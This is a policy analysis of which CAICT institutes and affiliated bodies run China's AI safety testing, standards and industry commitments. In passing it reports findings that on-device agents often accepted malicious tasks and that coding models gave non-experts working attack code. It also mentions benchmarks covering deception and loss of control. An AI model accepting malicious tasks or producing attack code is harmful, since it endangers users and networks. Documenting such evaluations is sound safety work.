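An AI smartphone has a built-in language model or agent and holds its owner's messages, photographs and payment details, so several parts of CAICT have a reason to examine one. CAICT had at least two projects on such phones in 2026. One was a test in its 2026 safety evaluations, which ChinAI lists under AI applications. The other was a draft standard on the security of AI devices, which CAICT credits to its terminal laboratory, CTTL-Terminals.

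### AI smartphones

| | Smartphone test | Draft device standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | CAICT, with AIIA; the institute is unknown | CTTL-Terminals |
| What it covers | The phone's AI safety and security capabilities, with no public detail | Models, agents, the operating environment and data on the device |
| Who takes part | Companies that register a product | Phone makers, app companies and other firms that comment on the text |
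| What comes out | Certificates and published findings | Technical requirements for devices |
| Stage in spring 2026 | Registration, with tests planned for June and July | Draft for comment, under discussion on 15 April |

The AI Research Institute is the most likely leader of the smartphone test, because it has the clearest record of testing models among CAICT's institutes. But the terminal laboratory specializes in phones and may well do part of the work.

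The draft standard covers more of the phone than a test of the model's answers would. According to CAICT, it has requirements for adjusting a model on the device, checking an agent's identity and limiting its access, and isolating the chips that speed up AI calculations. It also has requirements for protecting data from start to finish and for the compliance of the content the phone generates. Experts from Apple, Samsung, Honor, OPPO, Tencent and other companies commented on the draft at a meeting of the China Communications Standards Association in Yichang. They asked how to balance security with ease of use, and which company should be responsible for which security function.

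CAICT has published nothing showing that the test and the standard share criteria. The standard was still a draft in April, so the summer tests probably didn't use a finished version. The experts in Yichang also discussed how the draft should fit with other standards, which suggests this was unsettled.

The two projects do share subjects, mainly agents. CAICT had already tested on-device agents for the AI Safety Benchmark in the first quarter of 2026. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reports that the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The draft standard addresses the same problem through access controls, which limit the damage an agent can do after it has accepted a bad instruction. A phone's agent could refuse every malicious request in a test while the phone still let another app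 read the agent's data. A certificate from the summer tests is therefore poor evidence that a phone meets the draft standard.

CAICT also plans for the laboratory to improve its own system for testing AI devices. If that happens, phone makers may have two CAICT assessments to choose from, and they should state in their advertising which one a phone passed.

### Large model security

The work does not divide neatly between the AI Research Institute, covering a model's behaviour and content, and the Security Research Institute, covering networks, data and systems, though some of the earlier publications fit this division. The Security Research Institute's papers include CAICT's 2019 white paper on data security in AI and the 2020 framework for securing AI systems. The AI Research Institute measures hallucination, which is a matter of model behaviour.

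The later documents contradict it. The Security Research Institute's 2024 report on large models, written with Alibaba Cloud, covers hallucination, bias and illegal output as well as attacks. The AI Research Institute's December 2024 report covers software flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, which are an ordinary network security problem.

CAICT's January 2026 report mixes the two even more. It gives advice on hallucination tests and emotional dependence on chatbots, but also on patching cloud operating systems, closing unused ports and encrypting network traffic. CAICT also describes a database of AI vulnerabilities it is building, with procedures for security companies and independent researchers to report flaws. This sounds like work for the Security Research Institute, but CAICT doesn't say who runs it.

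Coding models show why the division is hard to maintain. A tester who asks a model for malicious code is examining the model's behaviour, but the code would harm somebody's network. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT tested 15 such models and found that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT published the full results in November 2025, together with a long report on AI safety that ranked the loss of human control over AI as a medium-to-low priority, because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely soon. Hacking and loss of control were thus part of one programme of work, which the newsletter credits to CAICT as a whole.

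A third institute, the Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute, had worked on the subject even earlier. It is named on the cover of *大模型可信赖研究报告（2023年）*, a report on how far people can trust large models, which CAICT and the AI company SenseTime published in December 2023. The report addresses risks including security flaws, privacy leaks, attacks, bias and misuse. Within about a year, three CAICT institutes were named on reports about much the same risks.

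The SenseTime report is also the best evidence for the common belief that the cloud institute once handled trustworthy AI. It shows that the institute was writing about the trustworthiness of models a year before the AI Research Institute's name appeared on a report, though it doesn't prove that the cloud institute ran the tests. If responsibility moved from one to the other, it probably did so during 2024.

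### The alliance, the key laboratory and the standards committees

CAICT does much of this work through bodies that it runs or belongs to. The most important is AIIA, whose secretariat CAICT provides. According to CAICT, its president, Yu Xiaohui, was also the alliance's secretary-general in July 2025. The two are therefore linked through the academy's leadership rather than through any one institute.

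Through AIIA, CAICT can bring companies into a project early. In June 2026, for example, CAICT began to set up an AIIA working group on token services (tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process). Twenty-two organisations had already joined, including Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and the three big state telephone companies, and CAICT invited others to apply. The alliance also produces industry standards and voluntary commitments, and runs tests. AI Safety in China reported that AIIA collected good practice from cloud providers and ran security tests after the agent program OpenClaw spread quickly through China in early 2026.

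AIIA has a Safety and Security Governance Committee. The best evidence of who staffs it is that Hu Naying, of the AI Research Institute's Department of Safety and Governance, heads a group in an AIIA committee, probably this one, judging by the subject. If so, the AI Research Institute contributes to the committee, but one group leader isn't enough to establish who staffs the rest of it.

CAICT manages the MIIT key laboratory for AI evaluation, whose full name is the AI Critical Technology and Applications Evaluation Laboratory, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. The laboratory is easy to confuse with an institute. Having the ministry's name in its title may give its tests more weight with companies than an institute's name would. On its registration page, CAICT credited the laboratory with the trustworthy AI tests of 2021.

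It is uncertain which institute staffs the laboratory. In the 2023 SenseTime report, CAICT thanked the laboratory for its strong support of the writing, which links the laboratory to the Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute at that time. The AI Research Institute may have taken it over along with the rest of the trustworthy AI work, but no known document confirms this.

MIIT's AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, works on rules for industry. In July 2025 it published a guide to building a system of standards for AI safety governance in the sectors that MIIT oversees. CAICT mentions the guide in its January 2026 report but doesn't say which of its own units, if any, supplies the committee's staff. CAICT separately led the proposal for an industry standard on how organisations should manage the risks of AI systems. The AI Research Institute is a plausible source of both the proposal and any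 CAICT staff on the committee, but the fact that its deputy director, Wu Tongning, speaks publicly about AI standards is only weak evidence for this.

The evidence is much better for TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety and made Wei Kai, the head of the AI Research Institute, one of the vice-chairs, according to AI Safety in China. The other vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. Although these are all security bodies, CAICT's seat went to the AI Research Institute rather than the Security Research Institute, which suggests that the academy now treats AI *anquan* as mainly the AI Research Institute's subject, at least in national standards.

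### The AI safety commitments

The AI safety commitments passed through all these layers without anyone naming an institute. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that it had researched, drafted and issued them through AIIA in December 2024. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that 17 companies signed at first, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. By January 2026 there were 22 signatories.

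The companies promised to act in six areas: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety. These areas span the fields of both the AI and the security institutes. Elmgren and colleagues thought the commitments closely resembled those that AI developers from around the world had made at the Seoul summit earlier in 2024.

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done. CAICT counted 43 practices in the disclosures, including ways of organising safety teams, testing models by simulated attack and preparing for emergencies. CAICT suggested that future testing could check whether these self-reported disclosures were true, so it evidently did not consider them verified as of January 2026. The commitments and the AI Safety Benchmark have the same sponsors, but a model's benchmark score cannot be inferred from its company's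 signature.

Later that month Yu Xiaohui presented an expanded version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. It adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and asks companies to guard against the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. CAICT led the work, but the members of CnAISDA launched the framework, so it formally belongs to a different body from the 2024 text.

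This change of sponsor has already caused a dispute. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and some other important companies were conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader replied under the article that there was no second round to sign, only a plan for later work, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the first commitments. The framework's text partly supports the reader, because it is written on behalf of CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions, and lists no companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that the company had backed away from the commitments.

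AIIA has since used the same method for agents. AI Safety in China reported that thirteen companies signed a separate set of commitments on agent safety in early February 2026.

### Who speaks for CAICT abroad

CnAISDA began in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It had eight founding members, including CAICT, Tsinghua University, Peking University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Its Chinese name describes it as a network, which is more accurate than the "association" in its English name. Elmgren and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, it had no dedicated staff or budget.

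CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found few signs that it would test models itself. Members such as CAICT test models under their own names. Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there. The China Center for Information Industry Development, which like CAICT is under MIIT, is also a member.

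Three people have represented CAICT in or around CnAISDA. Yu Xiaohui presented the commitments as president of the academy. Wei Liang, a vice president, was listed as a speaker at the network's launch in Paris, according to DigiChina. He is probably the Wei Liang (魏亮) listed as first author of the Security Research Institute's CAICT framework of 2020, though they could be two people with the same name. Wei Kai is the only one of the three with a known post in an institute that tests AI, and Elmgren and colleagues list him among CnAISDA's leaders.

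The usual advice to foreign safety institutes is to approach CAICT about evaluations. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended this in October 2024, treating CAICT, AIIA and the key laboratory as one group. The advice is sound but limited, since it came two months before the earliest document known to name the AI Research Institute. That institute is now the best first contact for tests of language models. For phone agents, the best contact is CTTL-Terminals. An institute interested in poisoned data or attacks on AI systems should also speak to the Security Research Institute.

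Wei Kai is an especially useful contact because he also sits in CnAISDA and on the TC260 working group. The same study recommended TC260 as the counterpart for standards, so he now connects two of its suggestions. But cooperation that depends on him could weaken if he changed jobs. A written agreement should therefore name the institute responsible and specify who holds the test questions and whether partners may see results with the models' names attached.

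A foreign institute that wants to compare test results with CAICT needs to choose the subject as carefully as the office. AI Safety in China reported CAICT's view that foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with Chinese law, policy and values. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark in version 2.0, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. An institute interested in those two subjects should first ask the AI Research Institute whether it has run tests on them. Coding models would be an easier subject to start with, because CAICT has already published detailed results on them and both sides worry about cyberattacks.
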